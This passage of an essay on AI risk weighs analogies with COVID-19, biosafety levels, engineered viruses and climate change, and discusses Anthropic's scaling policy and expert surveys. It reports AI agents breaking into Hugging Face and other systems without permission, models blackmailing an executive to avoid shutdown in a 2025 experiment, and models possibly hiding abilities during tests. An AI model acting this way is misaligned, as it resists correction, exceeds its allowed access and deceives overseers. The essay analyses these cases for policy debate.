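A virus also runs out of people to infect. If each infected person passes it to three others when nobody is immune, the average falls to one when two thirds of people are immune, and the epidemic stops growing. Coogan disliked Shumer's comparison for this reason. In *AI Is Not Covid*, a daily editorial for a technology show, he argued that COVID-19 cases had to level off because the world has only 8 billion people. He thought AI itself was growing exponentially and had plenty of room to continue. But he expected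 its effects on daily life and society to come in a series of S-curves, each starting fast and flattening at some bottleneck, which would give people time to adjust.

Coogan leaves out that the first wave of COVID-19 slowed because people stayed at home. In most countries, only a small share of people had caught the virus by the spring of 2020. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, makes a similar mistake when he calls the virus "indifferent to human institutions" and contrasts it with AI, which has to pass through markets, regulation and slow-moving organisations. Lockdowns and closed borders affected the virus a great deal, and people can slow AI too, but only if they decide to.

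People disagree about whether AI will slow without such a decision. Recent progress may have been fast partly because developers have been spending much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because that spending cannot keep rising so quickly once it makes up a sizeable part of the total. Energy is a more distant limit, since AI uses less than 1% of the energy people produce, according to Coogan.

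The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that any intelligent system is limited by what it can learn from observation and experiment. Alexander answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of GPT has been more intelligent than the last and that some later one will pass humans. Both could be right, because a very intelligent system might still have to wait years for drug trial results, which would slow progress in medicine much more than in software.

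People may also adopt AI slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that organisations that predict crime or insurance risk mostly still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer ones are harder to check for safety. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread this slowly. Slow adoption would soften the shock to jobs that Shumer predicts, but it offers little protection against dangerous systems, which can do harm before most organisations have adopted them. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

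METR has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing. It also explains why nobody can predict a ceiling from the data. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the early measurements lead to very different estimates of where the curve will flatten. Epidemiologists faced the same difficulty in February 2020, but they knew the size of the population, which limited how many people could be infected.

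When COVID-19 appeared, people already knew what a respiratory virus could do. SARS in 2003 had shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries and kill people, and the 1918 influenza pandemic had shown how bad a pandemic could get. Extinction by AI has no precedents from which to estimate a base rate, and people disagree about how it could happen. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" for this reason. Precise estimates of the risk deserve distrust, and this applies to very low figures as much as to 10%.

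### The pandemic warnings that governments ignored

Before COVID-19, experts with good evidence had warned governments about pandemics for years, but governments still did not prepare.

In 2018 WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group of political leaders and health experts, to track the world's preparations for health emergencies. Its report *A World at Risk* appeared in September 2019, about three months before doctors noticed the first cases of COVID-19. The Board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world's economy. It based this on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which infected a third of the world's population and killed as many as 50 million people.

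Most countries could have reached an acceptable level of preparedness for $1 to $2 per person per year. The World Bank's *Pandemic Preparedness Financing* gives an average of $1.69. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, $1 to $2 each comes to about $8–15 billion a year. According to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020), the world had spent $11 trillion on its response to COVID-19 by October 2020.

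Preparation would not have saved all of that money, but it could still have been worthwhile. If a pandemic this expensive comes once a century, its average cost is $110 billion a year. Spending $8–15 billion a year on preparation is then worthwhile if it lowers the cost of the pandemic by 7% to 14%, even if it saves no lives.

Three months was too short for governments to act on the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's warning, but they had heard the same advice for a decade. After the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions recommended ways to prepare, most of which governments never carried out. The Board described a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest when it ends.

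By 2018 only a third of countries had the capacities that the International Health Regulations legally required. Fifty-nine countries had written national plans, but none had fully funded them. The G7 group of rich countries promised at four meetings to help 76 countries prepare, but did not check whether its members had done so. Manufacturers still made influenza vaccines with much the same slow methods as in the 1960s. The World Bank had created a fund to pay out early in an epidemic, but set such strict conditions for its insurance payments that the scheme was not working.

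Even after COVID-19, governments provided only a fraction of the money that preparedness needed, so the cycle continued. A likely reason is that voters reward politicians more for visible relief after a disaster than for preventing one.

This lesson applies to AI better than the one about February 2020, because the neglect came from governments and voters rather than from anything particular to viruses. They would probably also neglect any other danger that is rare, expensive to prevent and invisible until it arrives. Governments responded to COVID-19 on an enormous scale once people were dying, and scientists had a vaccine within a year. A similarly late response to an AI disaster would work only if the disaster left most people alive and in control.

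### Narayanan and Kapoor on extending the lesson to AI

In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that societies invest far too little in protection against catastrophes. They credited effective altruists with championing pandemic preparedness and thought expected-value calculations were a good way to reveal the shortfall. They saw the same neglect in computer security, where few experts study how one failure could cascade and disable most of the internet for a long time. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could be more than insurers can pay.

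They do not extend the argument to extinction by AI, because they consider the route to it speculative. They think AI worsens existing dangers, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, through causes that people already understand. If AI helps someone make a pathogen, they want governments to defend against pathogens, and they object to treating the problem as one of making AI systems share human aims. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their earlier work, they favour resilience and think that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

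They also believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from the dangers they take seriously. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, resigned. His resignation drew far more coverage than that summer's attacks by AI agents. This is a better example of distraction than most because both stories were about AI and came in the same year. But the attacks might not have had more coverage if Coxon had kept quiet, and his resignation may have led some people to read about them.

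Their position is consistent, because even if governments spend only a tenth of what a danger deserves, we can't infer from this how much any particular danger deserves. If extinction by AI is as unlikely as Ng thinks, governments are right to spend almost nothing on preventing it.

Understood dangers are harder to separate from speculative ones than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The whole internet has never failed for weeks, but they take that danger seriously because smaller failures have shown how each step could happen. Some steps towards losing control of AI have now happened too, such as agents breaking into a company without anyone telling them to. Others have not, such as an AI gaining the means to kill everyone. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many untested steps a danger can have before governments should ignore it.

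The AI Futures Project rejects giving risks a low priority just because they are speculative. It is right that "speculative" describes the evidence for a danger, not its size. But each untested step in the argument for a danger should still lower its estimated probability, which is a reason to spend less on it than on an established danger of the same size.

### The swine flu pandemic of 1976 that never came

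People remember the COVID-19 warnings of February 2020 because they came true. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, WHO tracked 1,483 epidemic events between 2011 and 2018, and none became anything like COVID-19. Someone who had treated each one as the start of a global catastrophe would have been wrong every time. A fair test of early warnings has to include these events, as well as cases in which governments acted and the danger never arrived.

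The United States had a false alarm in 1976 over a new influenza virus that never spread beyond Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. That winter, the virus infected soldiers at the base and killed one of them. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

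Ford may still have been right to prepare, since even sensible precautions against unlikely dangers usually look unnecessary afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a pandemic was 2% and that the vaccine would have prevented 100,000 deaths in one. The campaign would then have saved 2,000 lives in expectation, far more than were lost because of it.

The mistake was probably deciding too much at once. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, whom the US government asked to review the campaign, criticised officials for committing in March both to making the vaccine and to giving it to everyone. The officials had not said what evidence would make them reconsider, so they went ahead in October although no outbreak had appeared for eight months. They could have stored the vaccine and waited, but they had a serious reason not to, since influenza might have spread faster than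 doctors could vaccinate people.

The tools that AI company employees requested for slowing AI development would be like a stored vaccine. Governments can develop ways to monitor and slow AI without yet slowing it, just as the US government could have made the swine flu vaccine in 1976 without injecting anyone. Because AI's doubling time is months rather than days, governments would also have more time than President Ford's officials had to examine new evidence before using these tools.

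## Dangerous pathogens as a model for AI safety rules

Biologists have rules for keeping dangerous microbes inside the laboratory, and in 2023 Anthropic used them as a model for its own rules on AI. Laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous microbes, and by this analogy AI developers should do the same with more dangerous systems.

### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories choose among four sets of precautions, called biosafety levels (BSL-1 to BSL-4). Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health describe the levels in a manual first published in 1984.

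| Level | Typical microbes | What the laboratory needs |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Strains that don't normally make healthy adults ill | Hand-washing, basic protective clothing and surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Microbes that cause moderate illness, such as salmonella | Restricted access, trained staff, and a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Microbes that can kill people who inhale them, such as tuberculosis bacteria | A cabinet for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
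| BSL-4 | Deadly microbes that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | An isolated area with an airlock and filtered exhaust air, and either sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply |

Staff at a BSL-4 laboratory also have to decontaminate everything that leaves and record everyone who enters, as SafetySkills' *Biosafety Levels in the Laboratory* explains.

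A biosafety level (BSL) depends on a risk assessment of the planned work, including its volume and concentration, and not on the microbe alone, according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CDC advised BSL-2 precautions for routine tests on patients' samples but BSL-3 for growing the virus. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* is advisory, according to its foreword, and makes risk assessment its core principle because no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions.

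### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) "loosely" based the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) in its first Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels. The policy was a voluntary set of rules for preventing catastrophes, by which Anthropic meant events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Level | What the model can do | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
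| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to use | Security against opportunistic thieves, and training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely, or shows some ability to act and copy itself without help | Security that would stop most thieves other than states, and no release until experts have tried and failed to misuse the model |
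| ASL-4 | Left undefined until Anthropic was about to train an ASL-3 model | Left undefined |

Anthropic set separate requirements for storing a model and for letting people use it. A thief could misuse an unreleased model, so at ASL-3 the company had to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the requirements for the next level.

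### Why an AI model's level is harder to determine

A laboratory knows roughly how dangerous Marburg virus is before receiving a sample, because doctors have seen what it does to patients, but an AI developer learns what a new model can do mainly by training it and then testing it. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2023. The highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens, while Anthropic's higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were for systems that nobody had built.

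Anthropic's answer was to test models during training as well, with a margin for error. It measured their growth in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that older methods would need to train an equally capable model. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, and to design each test to give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model just misses triggering one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. It is then still below the dangerous level by a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the company can stop training in time.

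This works only if the developer knows how far a given test result is from danger. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its log of changes to the policy that its techniques in 2024 could not predict this margin with confidence. It dropped the fixed factor of six that year.

The tests then became even harder to interpret. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the third version of the policy. Anthropic had also supported a trial in a working biology laboratory, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

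When biologists don't know how dangerous a microbe is, they take strict precautions until they know more. Anthropic similarly adopted stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. But biologists can keep a microbe in a freezer while they study it. AI companies compete to release models, and each new model has to be studied afresh.

### What Anthropic kept and dropped in 2026

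Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, still uses the AI Safety Levels, but only as names for existing safeguards. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, programs that block requests and answers that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It stopped listing the safeguards that future levels would require because it had found such lists "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't significantly increase the risk of a catastrophe, and gives them some freedom in how to achieve this.

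Anthropic also dropped its general promise to pause, reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would determine how fast AI advances. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. In one, Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor and cannot yet argue convincingly that the risk is contained. In the other, all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

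Replacing lists with arguments makes the policy more like biosafety in one way, since a biosafety level is also the conclusion of an assessment. But biologists have much better evidence for their assessments, and usually much less money depends on the answer. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They were unhappy at first about the loss of the pause, but came to prefer the new version to a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept. The old version also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could force a costly pause.

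Anthropic can still choose to pause. In November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. He said the delay had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems. But UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports a warning to investors that Anthropic might not recognise in time when AI was sharply accelerating the development of its models. A threshold does not protect people if the company notices too late that a model has crossed it.

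### Manheim on attack surface, mitigation and standards

In *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024), David Manheim argued that AI and biological risks differ too much for the comparison to help. He grouped the differences into attack surface, mitigation and standards.

An attack surface is everything that an attacker could target. A pathogen's attack surface is the bodies of its hosts, which change little, have evolved defences over a very long time and have been studied intensively. AI could also do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, courts, politics and markets, few of which were built to withstand attack. Commenters objected that pathogens can attack crops too, and that immunologists would hardly call their field well understood. Manheim replied that the same reasoning applies to other hosts, and that biologists at least have reliable, if expensive, ways to get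 answers. He thought that AI developers cannot verify that a model is safe without deploying it.

Manheim is right that no single defence could protect all of AI's possible targets the way a vaccine protects a body. But this is a reason to borrow more from biosafety, because containing a dangerous system matters most when its targets are hard to defend. Having fewer kinds of target also doesn't make pathogens less deadly, because the human body is the target that matters most.

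Manheim contrasts well-established defences against disease with largely theoretical ones against AI. He puts spending on global health at "tens of trillions of dollars" a year, at least twice the true figure, which WHO estimated at $9.8 trillion for 2021, about a tenth of the world economy. Most of this pays for ordinary medical care, and governments have underfunded pandemic preparedness even since COVID-19. Health spending was still far larger than spending on AI safety, which he estimated had at most a few thousand people and a few tens of millions of dollars a year.

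He also notes that a treaty bans biological weapons while nothing similar covers AI. The treaty's record is worse than he suggests, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it in 1972.

Anthropic has used its ASL-3 protections since May 2025, and other companies have built similar classifiers. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse a model, and much less against a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

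Manheim's claims about standards are the most out of date. He wrote that doctors and laboratories know what to report and to whom, whereas nobody had settled what AI companies should report, and there was no organization to receive it. California, New York and the EU have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Reports of serious safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services under California's law and to the European Commission's AI Office under the EU's. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

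The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that calls for them to use independent auditors, but it is voluntary. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would stop states from adding requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of the bill's two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to remain in force.

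These reporting rules are new, and officials have little experience with them. Disease reporting is most valuable for the first few cases of an outbreak, which doctors can usually recognise. AI reporting will work the same way only if companies report small failures as well as disasters, and officials can tell which small failures matter.

Biosafety standards are also weaker than they sound. The CDC's manual is advisory, although separate federal rules bind American laboratories that hold the most dangerous microbes. Manheim thinks researchers generally accept the rules because their own safety depends on them, but he concedes that researchers often ignore precautions when the danger is only speculative. A badly contained model doesn't put its developer in comparable personal danger, so outside enforcement matters more for AI than for microbes.

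### Whether an analogy can be unhelpful in general

A commenter named Steve objected that Manheim's main claim was meaningless, because no one can say whether two things are more alike than different without knowing what the comparison is for. He used himself and Manheim as an example. They are nearly identical in a discussion of the heart and blood vessels, but they probably like different films.

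Steve also worried that people would use Manheim's title to dismiss good arguments. He imagined someone who wants to publish a superintelligent AI for anyone to use because they think spreading knowledge is always good. A fair reply is to ask whether that person would also publish a recipe for a new pandemic. The recipe is a counterexample to the claim that spreading knowledge is always good, however much AI differs from a virus.

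Manheim agreed that an ideal reasoner could separate the relevant similarities from the rest, but said people weren't doing so. He accepted comparisons that make a specific point. One was that countries may pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes their control. He rejected general claims such as "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are".

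Steve is right about the logic, as Bartha's two conditions also imply. Manheim objects to how people argue in practice, and his evidence is his own experience of these discussions. He also accepts the comparison between AI's exponential progress and COVID-19, though that comparison can mislead too.

### The engineered virus

Joe Carlsmith's comparison between AI and an engineered virus is narrower than the one with biosafety levels, and it depends on the fact that both can multiply. A virus makes a cell produce more viruses, which can infect other people, and an AI model is a set of computer files that anyone with access can copy exactly. In both cases, one escape can lead to more copies than anyone can track down, so preventing an escape is much easier than reversing one.

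To spread by itself, however, a model would also have to find computers to run on. The largest models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, while a virus finds what it needs in each new host. In 2023 Anthropic decided that a model belonged at ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without help. But it thought such a model was unlikely to last long in the outside world, and worried more that someone would steal it. In 2024 Anthropic concluded that these abilities did not call for ASL-3 safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

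A person's immune system can fight viruses that are new to it, and people who recover usually gain some protection. Computers have no defence that general, so engineers have to find and repair each weakness. But they can send a repair to millions of machines within days, far faster than anyone can vaccinate millions of people.

The commercial incentives for pathogens and AI models are almost opposite. Nobody profits from distributing a dangerous virus widely, but AI companies earn more when more people use their models, and some publish the weights for anyone to copy. A dangerous model could therefore spread because its developer released it before discovering the danger. Withholding it would reduce the company's sales and perhaps let competitors overtake it.

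A virus adapts to vaccines through random mutation and natural selection. Copies of an AI model don't mutate, so a defence that works against one should work against the others until someone retrains them. But a capable model could change its plan as soon as it met an obstacle. Anthropic warned in 2023 that an ASL-4 model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities during some tests, which a virus can't do.

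Like the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models have reached outside computer systems without permission during tests. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents in July 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. The barriers that companies put around models can therefore fail, as laboratory containment sometimes does. But to resemble an escaped virus, the agents would also have had to copy themselves, find computers to run on and avoid shutdown. That is much harder than getting into another company's systems, and the incidents don't show that the agents could do it.

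These agents escaped during tests, which is a problem for any scheme that copies the biosafety levels. A laboratory can usually choose its precautions before anyone opens the vial. But an AI developer tests a model partly to find out how much containment it needs, and has to run the test inside some containment. The developer therefore has to prepare for a more dangerous model than it expects to find.

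## Climate change as a model of evidence and expert agreement

People who warn about AI often compare it with climate change, although the 2023 statement does not list climate change. In both cases, experts warn of a danger the public cannot yet fully see. Those who make the comparison argue that people should therefore defer to AI experts, as they should to climate scientists. Some also liken people who dismiss AI risk to people who deny climate change.

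Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, complains that the world has built treaties, disclosure rules and a scientific panel for climate change but almost nothing for the loss of human control over AI. He invests in AI companies and gives a lot of weight to warnings from the people who build the technology. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, adds that both debates centre on a point of no return, but notes that people understand the effects of advanced AI much less well than those of climate change. The argument for deferring to experts on AI risk depends on how much that difference matters.

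### Why people can defer to climate scientists

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the Earth gives off. Scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, which is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth takes in and the energy it loses, in watts per square metre. It grows with the logarithm of the concentration:

radiative forcing ≈ (3.7 to 4) × log₂(new concentration ÷ old concentration)

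Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7–4 watts per square metre, whether the concentration rises from 280 to 560 parts per million or from 560 to 1,120. Carbon dioxide already absorbs nearly all the radiation at the wavelengths it absorbs best, so adding more mostly increases absorption at neighbouring wavelengths, where it absorbs less.

The warming caused by extra carbon dioxide is hard to calculate because a warmer Earth has different clouds, less ice and more water vapour, which change the temperature again. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, concluded in 2021 that doubling the carbon dioxide concentration would probably warm the Earth by 2.5–4°C in the long run. The concentration rose from about 280 parts per million before industrialisation to about 425 in 2025, which is 0.6 of a doubling on a logarithmic scale.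 Holding it there would eventually produce 0.6 times the IPCC's range, or 1.5–2.4°C of warming, ignoring other gases and the particles that cool the planet.

Scientists can check such calculations against a long record. Global thermometer records start in 1850 and continuous carbon dioxide measurements in 1958, and air trapped in Antarctic ice goes back 800,000 years. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that extra carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. A brighter sun would have warmed both. Balloons and satellites later recorded the pattern Manabe and Wetherald had predicted.

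John Cook and colleagues (2013) read the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. About a third took a position on whether people were causing global warming, and 97% of those agreed that they were. Mark Lynas and colleagues (2021) examined newer papers and put the agreement above 99%. This agreement deserves trust because scientists reached it by methods that others could check. But it covers only the cause of warming, and scientists who share it may disagree about how much damage warming will do or how much governments should spend to prevent it.

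### The missing steps between capability and catastrophe

AI researchers have also found some regular relationships. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers used more computing power, by about 11% for every tenfold increase. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete, have also grown fairly steadily.

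To estimate the risk of catastrophe from these trends, a forecaster would need to know how lower error turns into dangerous abilities, how often a system with those abilities does something harmful, how often people fail to stop it, and how much damage follows. There is no accepted equation for any of these steps. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they could measure carbon dioxide precisely but could not agree whether doubling it would warm the Earth by 0.01°C or 10°C.

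Researchers have observed some failures directly, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Chatonsky also describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic put 16 models in a simulated company and threatened them with shutdown. Most tried to blackmail the executive making the decision. The experiment is good evidence that models can behave badly without anyone telling them to, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situation to bring out such behaviour.

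Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. By contrast, a climate scientist asked about the effect of doubling carbon dioxide can give a range and explain where each end comes from.

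### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ* on its methods. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the survey went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

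In answer to one question, respondents estimated the chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Some very high answers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the 2023 mean as 16.2%, so the mean rose much less than the median. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the latest round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

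These figures cover other outcomes as well as extinction. The answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The latest respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The two events differ, but it is hard to see why they should be 56 years apart.

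Survey results also depend on who is asked. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a similar question, the mean was 50.5%. People who go to such events are probably more worried than most, and a survey with a 10% response rate could be skewed in the same way, though less severely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also points out that experts have no track record of predicting human-level AI. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rains on about a tenth of the days given a 10% chance of rain, but we can't test a 10% chance of extinction this way.

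Experts agree more when asked a less extreme question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. But "catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The dollar figure is about a hundredth of what the world had spent on COVID-19 by October 2020, so a person could agree with all these judgements and still think extinction extremely unlikely.

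### Agreement that a danger exists and agreement on its size

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is probably AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. After an interim report, the first full edition appeared in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* page. The second, by more than 100 experts, followed in February 2026. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was.

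*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial in The Korea Times, cites the International AI Safety Report to show that predictions of extinction are far from an expert consensus. This is correct, but there is also no expert consensus that extinction is very unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% agree that the danger exists but disagree widely about how likely it is.

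Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. He thinks outsiders can usually trust a consensus, but that these researchers don't have one. A reader replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy because both are far too high.

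Whether the reader is right depends on the policy. Research on AI safety could be worth its cost at either figure, since even at 1%, a billion dollars would match malaria charities if it removed 0.24% of the risk. But the case for slowing AI could depend on which figure is right. For example, with invented numbers, a two-year delay might remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, but 50 million people would die because cures came later.

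| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved by the delay | Lives lost to later cures | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.2 million | 50 million | No |
| 25% | 205 million | 50 million | Yes |

The researchers are divided along these lines too. In the 2024 round, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of 2026, but the two questions are too different to show by how much.

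### Ball on who counts as an expert

In October 2026 the science writer Philip Ball objected in Prospect to treating the people who build AI as the authorities on whether it will kill everyone. He was dismayed that journalists had repeated the warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger without asking what qualified them to judge. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate, and that its enthusiasts and doomsayers both advertise how powerful the technology is. He also thinks AI researchers have always had a strange idea of the human mind. The field's founders thought chess was a good test of human-like intelligence, and some of them expected machines to think like people within a couple of decades.

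Concern about AI risk extends well beyond the AI companies. In the AI Impacts survey, half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something comparable. Portfolio explains that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the survey, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it draws on. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely.

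This reply only partly answers Ball's objection, because the respondents are still AI researchers. Someone who is good at training neural networks is not necessarily good at predicting epidemics, wars or how governments behave in a crisis. In climate research, physicists calculate the warming, while ecologists, crop scientists and economists study its effects. A comparable assessment of AI would need biologists, security specialists and political scientists for the later steps, and Ball is right that the public hears much less from them. His point about the human mind matters less here, since an AI system does not have to think like a person to break into a company's computers.

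SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes a series of interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the series, admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Employees are excellent witnesses to what happens inside their companies, such as whether a safety test failed, but they have no special insight into the probability of extinction.

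The suspicion that warnings are advertising also has limits. According to the Bloomberg editorial, Anthropic conceded in a regulatory filing that its products may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This was probably not a sales pitch, because investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk from them. But the threat of lawsuits also means companies tend to list every danger they can think of.

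### The calculation about igniting the atmosphere

Physicists once used calculation to assess an unprecedented extinction risk, which was a better method than asking each other for percentages. In 1942 Edward Teller, who was working on the atomic bomb, wondered whether an explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and start a reaction that spread around the world. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others investigated. The reaction could sustain itself only if it released energy faster than the hot air lost it. They calculated that it could not sustain itself, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

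Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote a fuller account in 1946. They found that, even under assumptions that favoured ignition, the air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as the reaction released it. They still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and few experiments supported it.

Homeland Security Newswire uses this history to argue that extraordinary claims about AI need extraordinary evidence. One of its examples is Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. An outcome's severity doesn't make it more probable. But before the physicists tested the bomb, they looked for and found evidence that it wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, rather than waiting for Teller to prove that it would. Taking the same approach to AI would mean asking developers to show that a system is safe before they build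 it. Chatonsky also puts the burden of proof on developers.

Developers cannot yet calculate whether the controls on an AI system will hold. They would have to compare something like the rate at which the system finds ways around its controls with the rate at which people find and close them, and no known law gives either rate. Tests cannot replace this calculation if a capable system can hide its abilities during them.

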